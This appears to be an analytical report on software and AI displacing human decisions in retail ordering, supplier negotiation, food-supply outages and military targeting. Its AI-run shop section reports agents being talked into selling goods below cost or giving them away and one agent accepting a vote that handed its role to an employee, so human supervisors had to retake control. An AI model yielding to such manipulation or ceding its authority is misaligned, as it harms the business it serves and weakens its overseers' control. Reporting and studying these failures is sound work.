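Suppose a shop sells 20 packs a day, orders daily and waits two days for delivery, so its target is three days' sales, or 60 packs, plus perhaps 10 in reserve. If 25 packs are on the shelf and 30 are on the way, the software orders 15. A buyer can improve on that figure only if she has information the software lacks, such as news of roadworks outside the shop.

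Amazon is the best-documented case of a retailer handing this step to algorithms. In 2011 its inventory management was still largely manual. According to Amazon Science, the company then ran randomised trials for several months, in which managers handled some media products as usual and algorithms handled others. Managers could override the algorithms but did so only a small percentage of the time. Amazon extended the approach to groceries and other consumables, and around 2014 it made some categories "100% automated". The company reports that more products stayed in stock and costs fell, but gives no figures.

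Current and former employees described the same period to Bloomberg, in a report the Los Angeles Times published as *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018). At first, a manager who heard that a brand was planning an advertising campaign could simply raise the order. Later, managers had to justify overriding the software, and the push to automate made them reluctant to do so. Elaine Kwon, who managed suppliers at Amazon from 2014 to 2016, nevertheless thought the automated model was better. A low override rate is fair evidence that the software works when overriding is easy, but if managers must justify each override, it may only mean that they have stopped trying. This is one reason to look at field studies of what overrides achieve.

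Amazon also took decisions away from its buyers without automating them, by letting outside sellers on its marketplace choose their own products, quantities and prices. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that marketplace sales overtook those of Amazon's own retail team in 2015, and that one marketplace employee could produce more growth than a retail team of 15. According to Amazon Science, about 60 per cent of the store's sales go through the service that stores and ships goods for these sellers.

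### Negotiating with suppliers

Around 2016, companies that wanted to sell handbags or phone accessories in Amazon's short "lightning deals" stopped phoning their contact at Amazon and started logging in to a portal, which determined whether Amazon wanted the deal and how many units it would buy. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* describes negotiating with a portal as common for Amazon's suppliers. The software fully replaces Amazon's buyer, although the supplier can still decline the deal.

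Walmart uses a negotiation chatbot from the software company Pactum. In such systems, the buying company decides in advance which terms the chatbot may trade and within what limits. For example, it might let the chatbot offer faster payment in return for a discount of at least 2 per cent. The chatbot can then close deals within those limits, while people handle the suppliers who want something else.

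Walmart's Canadian business tested the chatbot for three months with 89 suppliers and five buyers, starting with purchases not meant for resale, such as shopping carts and fleet services. ProcureCon Supply Chain, a conference organiser, cites *Harvard Business Review* figures showing that the chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20 per cent. Fox Business's *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports Pactum's claim that its software negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at once and saved an average of 3 per cent.

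*Procurement in the Age of Automation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports larger savings. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, used automated negotiation for $1 billion of annual spending and saved 7 to 8 per cent compared with manual negotiation. Walmart International used it for more than $7 billion and gained at least 5 per cent. Automated negotiation in the article includes online auctions, so the figures do not measure the effect of AI agents alone.

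Pactum claims more than 50 large customers, including the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize USA, and $55 billion of spending "under management". The customer list is weak evidence that grocers have handed over decisions, because it doesn't show how much of that spending the software negotiated or who approved the results. In a Procurement Magazine interview (2026), Pactum conceded that major contracts and strategic suppliers still require human judgement, and said that buyers had lacked the time to negotiate with most suppliers. If so, much of this software makes decisions that no person was making before. It displaces human decision-makers only when it takes over contracts that buyers used to negotiate themselves.

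### Planning deliveries

A van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 billion billion different sequences, too many for any dispatcher to compare. Routing software commonly starts with a workable route, tries small changes such as swapping two stops, and keeps those that save time or distance. Amazon's software also chooses how to combine customers' orders and how to send them. Ashish Agiwal, the vice-president in charge, told Amazon Science that the software evaluates hundreds of millions of possible transport routes and optimises billions of order plans a day. Even one billion a day would be more than 11,000 a second, so people could not approve each one.

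People decided what the software has to achieve. Before Amazon promised one-day delivery in the United States in 2019, it used a simulation to estimate how much extra stock it would need, where to put that stock and how the promise would affect shipping costs. The simulation informed that one large decision, and routing software makes the many small ones that follow from it. Drivers still handle exceptions on the road.

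### Responding to disruption

When a port closes or a supplier's factory burns down, software can identify the orders affected and suggest other suppliers or routes. Fully automated software would also place the replacement orders. Past data is less useful for this than for forecasting, because serious disruptions are rare and differ from one another. During the COVID pandemic, Amazon's staff changed the rules to limit how much stock outside sellers could send to its warehouses, and later rebuilt parts of the system.

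Gartner (2026) predicts that software will resolve 60 per cent of supply-chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. People could still handle every serious case at that level, because a late lorry and a closed port each count as one disruption. For now, Gartner recommends that companies fully automate only low-risk decisions, because the technology is immature and good data is often missing. It also cites an October 2025 survey of 509 supply-chain leaders, who expected AI-driven changes in ways of working to influence performance more than anything else over the next two years. Because the survey covered expectations, it provides little evidence of which decisions companies had already handed over.

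### What the adoption surveys measure

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) provide more direct figures in *The state of AI in 2026*. They surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026 for McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. They asked to what extent respondents' organisations were using AI agents in each business function. They defined agents as systems based on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps by themselves.

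Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent reported "scaling" agents (going beyond experiments and pilots) in one or more functions, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent. But most of that growth was outside supply chains. Only 5 per cent of all respondents reported scaling agents in supply-chain or inventory management, compared with 9 per cent in service operations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade summary of the survey.

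That 5 per cent is a poor guide to how many supply decisions software makes. The survey misses much of the older automation because it counts only agents built on a foundation model. It would exclude Amazon's 2014 ordering system, which bought stock without approval. The survey also includes some newer systems that leave the decision to a person, because it defines agents by what they are capable of. An agent that drafts orders and waits for a buyer's signature could count. Respondents also described their own organisations, and nobody audited their answers.

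Gartner's forecasts for 2030 are far higher. Gartner (2026) estimates that 5 per cent of companies used agentic features in their supply-chain software in 2025 and predicts that 60 per cent will by 2030. It expects spending on software with such features to rise from less than $2 billion to $53 billion over the same period, but warns that use will lag behind availability. Gartner (2025) had earlier predicted that, by 2030, half of the supply-chain products that span several business functions will use agents to execute decisions autonomously. A company can buy such a product and leave the autonomous mode switched off, so even an accurate sales forecast would not show whether people still approve the orders.

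### AI agents that run shops

In 2025 and 2026, researchers let AI agents make nearly all the decisions in a few real shops. The AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, put a version of Anthropic's Claude model in charge of a small shop in the AI company's San Francisco office. The shop was little more than a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment, but the agent had to choose stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in the first phase, when employees goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

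For the second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent as "chief executive" to set goals and approve strategy. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, The Decoder reported, although serious flaws remained. At one point the shop's agent accepted a vote that made an employee the actual chief executive, and the human supervisors had to take back control. The AI supervisor evidently improved the shop's pricing, but the people running the trial were still the last safeguard. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar vending machine to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

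In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco with a three-year lease and a budget of $100,000. An AI agent named Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna ordered too many candles, according to the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It priced a mug at $28 and a handful of pistachios at $14, and the shop had not yet made a profit, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by the Shop! Association, a retail trade body.

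Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment had grown to include several shops and cafes by June. These trials show that an agent can handle every step from choosing a supplier to setting a price without anyone approving each one. They are much weaker evidence that it does this well. Andon Labs had no matching shop under a human manager, and many customers probably came because of the AI. The founders also kept control of the decisions that limited their losses, including the budget.

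### AI players in the Beer Game

Simulations allow the repeated comparisons that a single shop can't provide. The Beer Game, the classroom exercise in which people often order badly, has four players in a line: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week the factory decides how many cases to produce, and the others decide how many to order from the next player up the line. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players cannot talk to one another. Shipments typically take two weeks to arrive, and orders also take time to pass up the line. Storing a case costs 50 cents a week, and owing one to a customer costs $1. The players try to minimize the total cost for the whole chain.

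In the standard game, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks, then eight a week. This change usually sets off the *bullwhip effect*, in which swings in orders grow as they move up the chain. The retailer runs short and orders extra to refill its shelves. The wholesaler sees only the larger order, takes it for a rise in demand and adds its own margin. Players also forget the cases already on the way and in effect order them twice, so everyone has too much beer when the orders arrive weeks later.

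Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language models and ran the game 30 times under identical conditions. Their human benchmark came from more than 100 students in 12 cohorts at Georgia Tech. The best configuration combined a small model, Qwen-3 4B, with a budget limit and live information about customer demand for every player. It cut costs by 80 per cent compared with the average student team. (The paper's results table gives the model a different name, Qwen2.5 3B.)

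A few disastrous games raised the students' average cost. In the 20-week version it was 3,207, while the median team's cost was 1,735 and the best team's was 695.5. The best AI configuration had a cost of 652, which is 62 per cent below the median team and 6 per cent below the best. This supports the claim that a well-configured model can order beer better than most students. However, GPT-5 mini without any extra help had a cost of 2,142, a third less than the average team but 23 per cent more than the median team.

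### The agent bullwhip

The AI players were also unreliable. Even with the same demand, instructions and starting stock, GPT-5 mini's worst run over 25 weeks cost more than twice its average. Long and colleagues call the underlying problem the *agent bullwhip*. It is the variation in a player's order for a given week across identical games, whereas the ordinary bullwhip is the swing in orders within one game. The variation was small for the retailer and grew with each player further up the chain. It also grew from week to week, because a slightly different early order changes the stock and backlogs on which later orders depend. It persisted even when customers bought four cases every week, so changes in demand could not have caused it.

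The authors derive a lower bound for this growth in a simplified chain whose players all follow an order-up-to rule. If the retailer's target contains a random error, the variance that this error adds to orders grows on average by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

with each step up the chain. Here θ is the number of weeks of demand that the stock target covers, and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order. If θ is 3 and λ is 0.2, Γ is 2.6. Over the three steps from retailer to factory, the variance grows at least 17-fold, so the factory's orders swing about four times as widely. Language models need not follow this rule, but the calculation shows how a minor inconsistency in one shop can become a large problem for its suppliers' suppliers.

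Asking each model for 10 or 100 answers and using the most common one didn't solve the problem. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a stable ordering policy and often repeated the same mistakes, such as overreacting to a backlog. A budget limit worked better because it blocked panic buying. Further training also worked better. The model played groups of simulated games and learned to favour decisions that had led to lower costs than the same player's decisions in the other games.

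| Set-up, 25-week game | Average cost | Variation between runs (standard deviation as a share of the average) | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini, untrained | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B, untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

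Both remedies would be harder to apply in a real supply chain. The budget limit in this test was twice the total customer demand for the game, which the researchers knew but a real buyer would have to guess. If the limit is too low, the agent can't respond to a genuine rise in demand. The successful training used one shared model that learned from all four positions. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on its own costs, the chain performed worse than with the untrained model. Real retailers and wholesalers are usually separate companies that guard their cost data, so their situation resembles the test with separate models.

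The choice of comparison limits the result further. Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which students and experienced managers played the Beer Game about equally well, so using students is less of a weakness than it seems. But large retailers don't run their supply chains with people who order from memory and cannot talk to one another. Many already use automatic replenishment, and the study doesn't test the language models against a well-tuned order-up-to rule. The game also has only one product, which never spoils, and no supplier ever goes bankrupt or lies about a delivery. The study gives some support to the premise that machines can match people at routine ordering, but almost none to the premise that they can do so in the weeks when a human buyer would be most useful.

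### From approving orders to setting limits

Amazon, the company whose practices are best documented publicly, has largely removed human approval of routine forecasts, orders and routes. This is formal displacement, but not all of the people who made those decisions left. Vendor managers became "more auditors than doers", as TheWrap puts it, and now look for faulty inputs instead of choosing how many units to buy. When Amazon's software kept misjudging demand for products as simple as white socks, a review found 58,000 colour categories in its data, many of them spelling variants. Staff standardised the colours and the forecasts recovered. Correcting each sock order by hand would have hidden the fault, so the new role was probably more useful in this case.

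Jobs also seem to be shifting more than disappearing so far. In the McKinsey survey, 14 per cent of respondents at organisations using AI said that it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, while 32 per cent had expected this the year before. Respondents most often expected further cuts in service operations and supply-chain management.

People who set limits for software instead of approving its decisions stay in control only if they can find out what it did and why. Salal Humair, a vice-president in Amazon's supply-chain team, told Amazon Science that hundreds of people there answer questions from sellers and others, such as why a product's stock level has changed, and that a single answer can take hundreds of staff hours. Amazon was developing ways to make its systems easier to explain. Until those methods work, a manager can change a limit in minutes but may need weeks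 to learn whether it was the right one to change.

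## Food supply when release and ordering are automated

A software failure is a worse problem for a food manager than an order she cannot explain. If she cannot find out why the software ordered forty crates of chicken, she can still sell them, but if the software stops working, she may not know which crates are safe, where they should go or whether she may let them leave. Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School, wrote about this problem in February 2026. He argues that food now moves because databases and automated approval systems recognise it. If a system cannot confirm a shipment, nobody can release, insure, sell or legally distribute it, even if the food is good. Meanwhile, firms are dropping the manual procedures and training that would let people step in.

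### Three claims that need different evidence

Alzuhair's essay argues that food supply depends on digital authorisation, so a corrupted record can strand a full lorry, and that software now allocates food by rules that people cannot easily question or override. It also argues that the manual fallback is disappearing because firms treat paper procedures as a cost and stop training staff for overrides that nobody expects them to perform. A shortage of workers in transport, warehousing and public health inspection makes this worse.

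Each claim could be true without the others. A depot that runs on a simple barcode database, with rules anyone could explain, still stops if the database fails and nobody has a paper form. A retailer whose staff don't understand its forecasting model might still have excellent drills for working on paper. The third claim matters most for the argument that competition will remove human decision-makers, because if it is true, their removal would be hard to reverse.

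### Five outages

The case closest to Alzuhair's picture is the ransomware attack on JBS, the world's largest meat company. On 30 May 2021 it hit servers that supported the company's North American and Australian operations. Processing plants halted even though the animals, staff and buildings were there. Alzuhair writes that some Australian farmers managed to override the systems, but does not explain how. JBS restored its systems largely from backups, so manual work seems to have played a small part in the recovery. On 3 June the company announced that all its plants were running again and that it had lost less than a day's production. It also paid the attackers $11 million.

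In November 2024, ransomware hit Blue Yonder, an American company that hosts supply-chain software for retailers. Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, lost access to the system that ran its warehouses for fresh food, and its staff switched to a back-up process. Starbucks managers worked out employees' hours by hand. Grocers can train their own depot staff to work through an outage, but they rely on the supplier to restore the software, and some Blue Yonder customers waited more than a week.

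United Natural Foods (UNFI), a wholesaler that delivers to more than 30,000 locations in North America, suffered a cyber intrusion on 5 June 2025. The intrusion interrupted supplies to shops including Whole Foods and forced staff to process orders manually (Cybersecurity Dive, 2025). UNFI restored electronic ordering and invoicing before the end of the month (SC Media, *UNFI expects financial hit from cyberattack as recovery continues*, 2025).

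UNFI's *United Natural Foods, Inc. Provides Business Update* (2025) estimates that the attack reduced sales by $350 million to $400 million and net income by $50 million to $60 million, before any insurance payment. Manual work accounted for a fairly small part of the loss. Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) puts the pre-tax cost at $65 million to $75 million, including about $20 million for extra labour, spoilage and inefficient workarounds and $5 million for outside experts. Most of the rest was presumably profit lost on sales that UNFI could not make.

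Cybersecurity Dive later reported that UNFI's sales for that 13-week quarter were $7.7 billion. A normal week would therefore have brought in about $620 million. If the whole loss fell between 5 June and the end of the month, UNFI made roughly five-sixths of its normal sales over those weeks, though sales were probably much lower in the first days.

Marks & Spencer (M&S), the British food and clothing retailer, discovered on 19 April 2025 that attackers had entered its network two days earlier by impersonating someone with access. It shut down many of its systems to contain the attack. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, says shop staff worked in ways they had not used for 30 years. All the shops kept trading, but food ran short at first, and manual processes caused extra waste and logistics costs, according to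 S&P Global's *Retailers' cyber attack recovery is slowed by logistical scale and complexity* (2025). Online clothing orders stopped for about seven weeks. Norman expected work on some background systems to continue into October or November.

M&S first estimated that the cyber attack would reduce its profit by £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. Its *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) records £131.3 million of incident costs and £100 million from insurers. Food sales rose 7 per cent from the previous year, but the food business's profit fell from £491.8 million to £444.5 million. Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026) attributes the fall to more waste and price reductions in the first half of the year.

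Hackers attacked the Co-op, a British grocer owned by its members, on 25 April 2025. Its security team noticed within minutes and restricted the intruders, but the following week it found software on the network trying to connect to a website that the attackers controlled. The team then blocked all communication in that part of the network and rebuilt about 40 key pieces of equipment. Rob Elsey, the Co-op's chief digital information officer, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that service returned after around 14 days. During those two weeks, depots used manual processes and staff ordered food for the shops under continuity plans.

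Co-op's *Half-year Report* (2025) says that manual processing restricted the volume of goods the company could handle. It estimates that the cyber attack had cost £206 million in revenue and £80 million in profit by early July. Co-op News' *Co-op Group says cyber attack cost £206m in lost sales* puts the expected loss of profit for the full year at £120 million. The BBC's *Co-op says cyber-attack cost it £206m in lost sales* (2025) reports that the attack left shelves empty and that the disruption was worst in some rural areas where the Co-op is the only large supermarket.

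### What the outages say about dependence and fallback

Morrisons, UNFI, M&S and the Co-op still moved food without the usual digital confirmation, but more slowly, in smaller amounts and with more waste. Alzuhair's first claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. Losing the system makes releasing food expensive and reduces how much is released, but it stopped work only at JBS. His point about the law also needs qualifying. British and EU food law requires businesses to know who supplied their food and which businesses they sold it to, but the general rule does not require computer records.

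The evidence that paper procedures have vanished is even weaker. When the MPs asked whether the Co-op's paper back-ups were ready, Dominic Kendal-Ward, the group's secretary and general counsel, replied: "They were there, but it is about how often you test them". None of these companies reported that its procedures had disappeared, though the fallback could handle only part of the normal load. Its capacity may well have shrunk over the years, but showing that would take results from the same depots before and after automation, which Alzuhair does not provide. He does get some support from Norman, who told the MPs that he was old enough to remember managing with clipboards when the attendance system failed. If mostly older staff have that knowledge, a company will lose it as they retire, even if it keeps the forms.

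Accounts from large companies that recovered and chose to talk may also be too optimistic. Norman said he had reason to believe that two other large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. A small packing firm with no spare staff or insurance might have fared much worse.

The Co-op's most useful fallback was its wholesale business, which ran on separate systems that the attack had not reached. The company used it to send about 350,000 cases of stock to 209 shops owned by independent co-operative societies. It also gave priority to "lifeline" shops in places such as the Highlands and islands, where customers have no competitor nearby. Standard ordering software doesn't make that kind of judgement about need unless somebody has written it into the rules, so it was worth keeping people who could make it, even though they were much slower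 than the software.

### Whether people must step in after 72 hours

Alzuhair's most specific claim is that digital records and physical stock begin to diverge within days, and that "after about 72 hours, manual intervention is required". He says this pattern is based on previous incidents but names none that shows a 72-hour limit. The limit does not fit the outages at the Co-op and JBS well. Co-op staff switched to manual work when the company cut off its systems, because the shops needed food the next day. JBS had all its plants running again after about four days.

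How long a food supply chain can do without people varies by product. It depends on how many days' stock each shop holds, how quickly the food spoils and whether the last orders went out before the failure. A shop that sells 20 packs of chilled chicken a day and has 25 on the shelf will run out on the second day, while a warehouse full of tinned tomatoes could last for weeks.

Diverging records matter most when the software comes back. Suppose the system fails at the shop in the earlier ordering example, which has a target of 70 packs, 25 on the shelf and 30 on the way. Over the next three days the 30 packs arrive, the depot sends another 20 on a paper note and customers buy 60, so 15 remain. If nobody enters any of this, the software still counts 55 packs when it restarts and orders 15 instead of 55. The shop will be 40 packs short, or two days' sales, just when everyone believes the crisis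 is over. Even after a one-day outage, staff have to count the stock and enter the paper records before they let the software order again.

### Attacks on ordinary software

All five outages began with criminals attacking computer systems, not with an AI system making a bad decision about food. At M&S and the Co-op, the attackers got in by deceiving people. At the Co-op, they answered enough security questions to have an employee's account reset. The same deception would have worked even if neither company had used machine learning.

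Wilkins misses this distinction in his Futurism article *AI Is Destroying Grocery Supply Chains*, where he retells Alzuhair's argument and presents the attacks as a result of AI's spread through the food network. But much of the disruption at M&S and the Co-op began when managers chose to switch systems off before the attackers could do more damage. The managers had the authority to stop the machines, but they lacked a good way to carry on afterwards.

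Alzuhair could fairly reply that customers facing an empty shelf don't care what caused it. He would be right about dependence, because the more of a supply chain is automated, with or without AI, the more of it stops when the systems do. To support his second claim, about decisions that nobody can question, he would need a case in which the software is running normally and gets the answer wrong.

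An official British government review describes an AI tool in Indian welfare schemes that combined several government databases into profiles of people claiming subsidised food. Errors in the data led to the removal of legitimate claims. People entitled to food went without it, even though food was available and the computers were running. A paper back-up would not have helped, because there was no outage to prompt officials to use it. Those people needed an explanation of the decision and an official who could reverse it.

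Advisers to the Food Standards Agency (FSA), the food regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, have taken up this concern. The FSA Science Council's *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* recommends that the agency publish guidance on responsible use of AI by food businesses. In each of several scenarios, participants in the project stressed human oversight, clear accountability, explanations for decisions and thorough validation of the tools. This is informed advice about what could go wrong, but it does not establish how often British food companies make decisions they can't explain.

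### What the UK review found at each stage

*Use of AI in the UK Food System*, the review that reports the Indian case, is also the main official study of how far AI has spread through British food supply. Zakaria, Bradford and colleagues at RAND Europe, a research institute, did the study for the FSA. They divided the food system into six stages and found at least one example of AI use at each.

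| Stage | Example | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Supply (growing crops and predicting yields) | CropLens AI identifies crops from satellite radar | 67% precision in October, 90% by late summer |
| Production | Robots pick strawberries for the Summer Berry Company | One person supervises 15 robots, which pick with 98% accuracy |
| Processing | An optical sorter removes stones and shells at Zeina Foods, a nut packer | Pistachio output rose from about 730 to 5,000 tons a year |
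| Distribution | Ocado, an online grocer, forecasts demand and adjusts supplier orders | Up to 20 million forecasts a day; one produce item in 6,000 wasted |
| Consumption | A platform plans meals for people with diabetes | 18 of 23 users reported more efficient planning; no control group |
| Waste | Cameras above IKEA's kitchen bins identify discarded food | IKEA halved its food waste by 2022 |

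Alzuhair cites official reviews as showing that AI tools are "embedded across most stages" of the food system. Wilkins goes further, calling AI deeply embedded in all six stages, but gives only one example for each, which isn't enough to support the claim. Zakaria and colleagues found 13 British uses in trade and company material and only four in academic research, along with 24 tools still in the laboratory. They saw no sign of large-scale adoption in production, where robots are costly and each one suits a particular crop. Their searches ended in early March 2024, so use has probably grown since. They also suspected that companies had not disclosed some uses for commercial reasons.

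The review's evidence was thinnest on distribution, which covers transport, storage and retail. Alzuhair's argument matters most at this stage, because this is where depots release food and shops order it. The review also does not count how many firms have abandoned manual procedures.

### What automation saves

The review's most impressive figures are on waste. Winnow, which makes the camera system for IKEA's bins, says a typical commercial kitchen throws away 5 to 15 per cent of the food it buys, mostly because it cooks too much. The company estimates that its product has saved about 45 million meals. Ocado uses its forecasts to avoid overstocking, and other software picks when to discount food before it expires.

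Nearly all these numbers come from companies that sell or use the technology. IKEA had also set a target of halving food waste, with strong management support, so the reduction can't all be credited to the cameras. A better measure would compare similar kitchens or shops with and without the software over the same months.

Even modest savings could outweigh the cost of an occasional outage, though. M&S's food profit of £444.5 million was 4.6 per cent of sales, which puts sales at about £9.7 billion. If better forecasting saved a business of that size 0.5 per cent of sales, it would gain about £48 million a year, roughly the whole fall in M&S's food profit in the year of the attack. The 0.5 per cent is an assumption, but if the real saving is close to it, a grocer that gave up automated forecasting to protect itself from one bad year a decade would earn less over that decade and throw away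 more food in the other nine years.

The calculation leaves out people whose only nearby shop is empty. It also leaves out insurance, which covered a third of M&S's first estimate of its losses and could make a company less careful about its fallback unless the insurer requires one. Both are reasons to keep the software and pay for a good fallback.

### A manual fallback that could work

The two British retailers drew different lessons about what the fallback should be. Nick Folland, M&S's general counsel, advised other businesses to make sure they could run on pen and paper. Elsey told the same committee that relying on paper and pen was "unsustainable" and that a company needs a separate set of systems, cut off from the main network, for its core services. But Norman had already said that a retailer can't really afford to do as banks do and keep perhaps three times the computing capacity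 it needs.

Instead of duplicating everything, a grocer could keep a small separate system for the stock list and the orders, which involve too many numbers for paper. It could use paper for the release decision, which needs a person to look at a crate and sign for it.

The depot that handles the chilled chicken should first settle who may release goods. Each shift needs a named quality controller and a deputy, either of whom can sign for a release whatever the main system shows. They should release a crate only if it comes from an approved supplier, its temperature log is complete and within the limit, and its date leaves enough time to sell it. They should hold everything else. Writing this down beforehand prevents arguments during the night. Kendal-Ward said the most valuable part of the Co-op's preparation was setting out how people would make decisions under pressure.

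The record can be simple. Every night the depot copies its stock list, batch numbers, use-by dates, approved suppliers and telephone numbers to an offline device and prints the essential pages. For each release, the controller fills in a numbered form with the batch, quantity, temperature, destination and time. One copy goes with the driver and the other stays at the depot, so staff can still trace a bad batch and later enter every movement into the restored system. Each shop orders what it received on the same day of the previous week and telephones with any large changes.

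If the depot normally dispatches 10,000 cases a day and can manage only 6,000 by hand, somebody has to choose which 4,000 to leave out. A list drawn up in advance could put short-dated food and isolated shops first and drop extra flavours of products such as yoghurt.

How often staff should practise depends largely on how fast they leave. If 40 per cent of a depot's workforce changes each year and the depot holds one drill a year, then just before the next drill up to 40 per cent of the staff will never have taken part in one. With a drill every three months, the figure is about 10 per cent. A short quarterly exercise on one product line, plus a full-day exercise once a year that includes restarting the software and correcting its stock figures, would probably be enough. New Food, a trade magazine, similarly says that companies piloting AI should test arrangements for downtime before they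 adopt a system, and should test demand models on seasonal peaks and disrupted supply as well as ordinary weeks. It cites a 2026 survey of British businesses in which only 5 per cent of those using AI had a formal written policy on it.

Outage drills need not be expensive. If a grocer expects one serious outage every ten years, and well-drilled staff would cut the cost of that outage by £20 million, the drills are worth £2 million a year. Taking 500 depot workers off their jobs for two days a year, at £20 an hour, costs £160,000 in wages, plus any loss from orders the depot fails to dispatch on those days.

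## AI that recommends military targets for human approval

A quality controller who doubts the software can check the crate's temperature in person, but an officer who approves a distant target knows it only through sensors, databases and the software that combines them. Armed forces that use targeting software generally still require a person's approval, so the dispute is about effective displacement, meaning whether that approval changes what happens.

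### From sensor data to a proposed strike

Suppose an army is searching for truck-mounted missile launchers. Its software first combines, or "fuses", drone video, radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted calls. It puts them on one map and timeline, then works out which records concern the same object. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a radar that measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour while a camera measures 38. Both sensors are probably tracking the same truck from different angles and with different delays, but crude software might display two trucks.

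Computer-vision models trained on large numbers of labelled images then search new footage for shapes that look like launchers and give each a confidence score. Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when targets are rare. If 100 of 100,000 vehicles are launchers, and the detector finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it flags 90 launchers and 999 other vehicles, so only 8 per cent of its flags are right. If a second sensor with the same error rates has to agree, 81 launchers and about 10 other vehicles remain, and 89 per cent of the flags are right.

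That improvement depends on the two sensors' errors being unrelated, and a good decoy can fool both. Extra sensors also don't help much when the error is in a database, because they can all confirm that a building stands at certain coordinates without showing what people use it for.

The next step is nomination, in which an analyst or the software adds a detection to the list of possible targets, with its location and supporting evidence. The software can rank the list by military value, urgency and the commander's priorities. For weapon pairing, it suggests a match for each target from the aircraft and missiles in range, based on their flight times and warheads. An essay reposted by skybrian, based on product demonstrations and training material, describes this process in the Maven Smart System, the American targeting software built by Palantir. Each column on the screen is a stage of the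 process, and targets move from left to right. Operators previously used eight or nine separate systems.

People still work at both ends of this sequence. According to officials in *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, Maven comes between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally taken part. Any of them might notice a mistake, but those later in the sequence mostly see what the earlier ones and the software pass on.

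### Gospel and Lavender

Public knowledge of Israel's two best-known targeting systems comes largely from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. His first investigation, in November 2023, described Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 in a day.

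Lavender, the subject of Abraham's second investigation in April 2024, marks people as suspected militants. It scores them from zero to 100 on data such as family ties and intercepted calls, according to Dawn's *AI on the battlefield*. At one stage it had marked about 37,000 people. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

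According to Abraham's sources, reviewers mainly confirmed that the target was a man. The military had approved wide use of Lavender after a sample of several hundred names suggested it was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A reviewer who checked only the target's sex, however long they took, would catch the women among them but approve nearly all the men.

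The sources also said that officers could accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative whom Lavender marked, according to +972's report as quoted in Newswav's *Artificial intelligence has brought a new way of war*. This limit was a human judgement, but people made it once, in advance, for a whole class of targets.

The Israeli military denies this account. It told the Guardian in 2024 that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence, and said its directives require them to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

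The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a directive shows what analysts were supposed to do, while the officers described what some of them did under pressure early in the war. But the testimony comes from a handful of anonymous people, and outsiders can't tell how typical the 20-second reviews were. Logs of how long each review took, which files the analyst opened and how many names the analyst rejected would settle much of the disagreement, but the military has not published any.

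### Maven in the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to detect objects in drone footage. The Maven Smart System now combines more than 150 kinds of data, according to the Los Angeles Times, and all the American armed services can use it. Its detection models have performed poorly with snow, dense foliage and decoys. Airwars reports that accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in deserts where the weather quickly changes the landscape.

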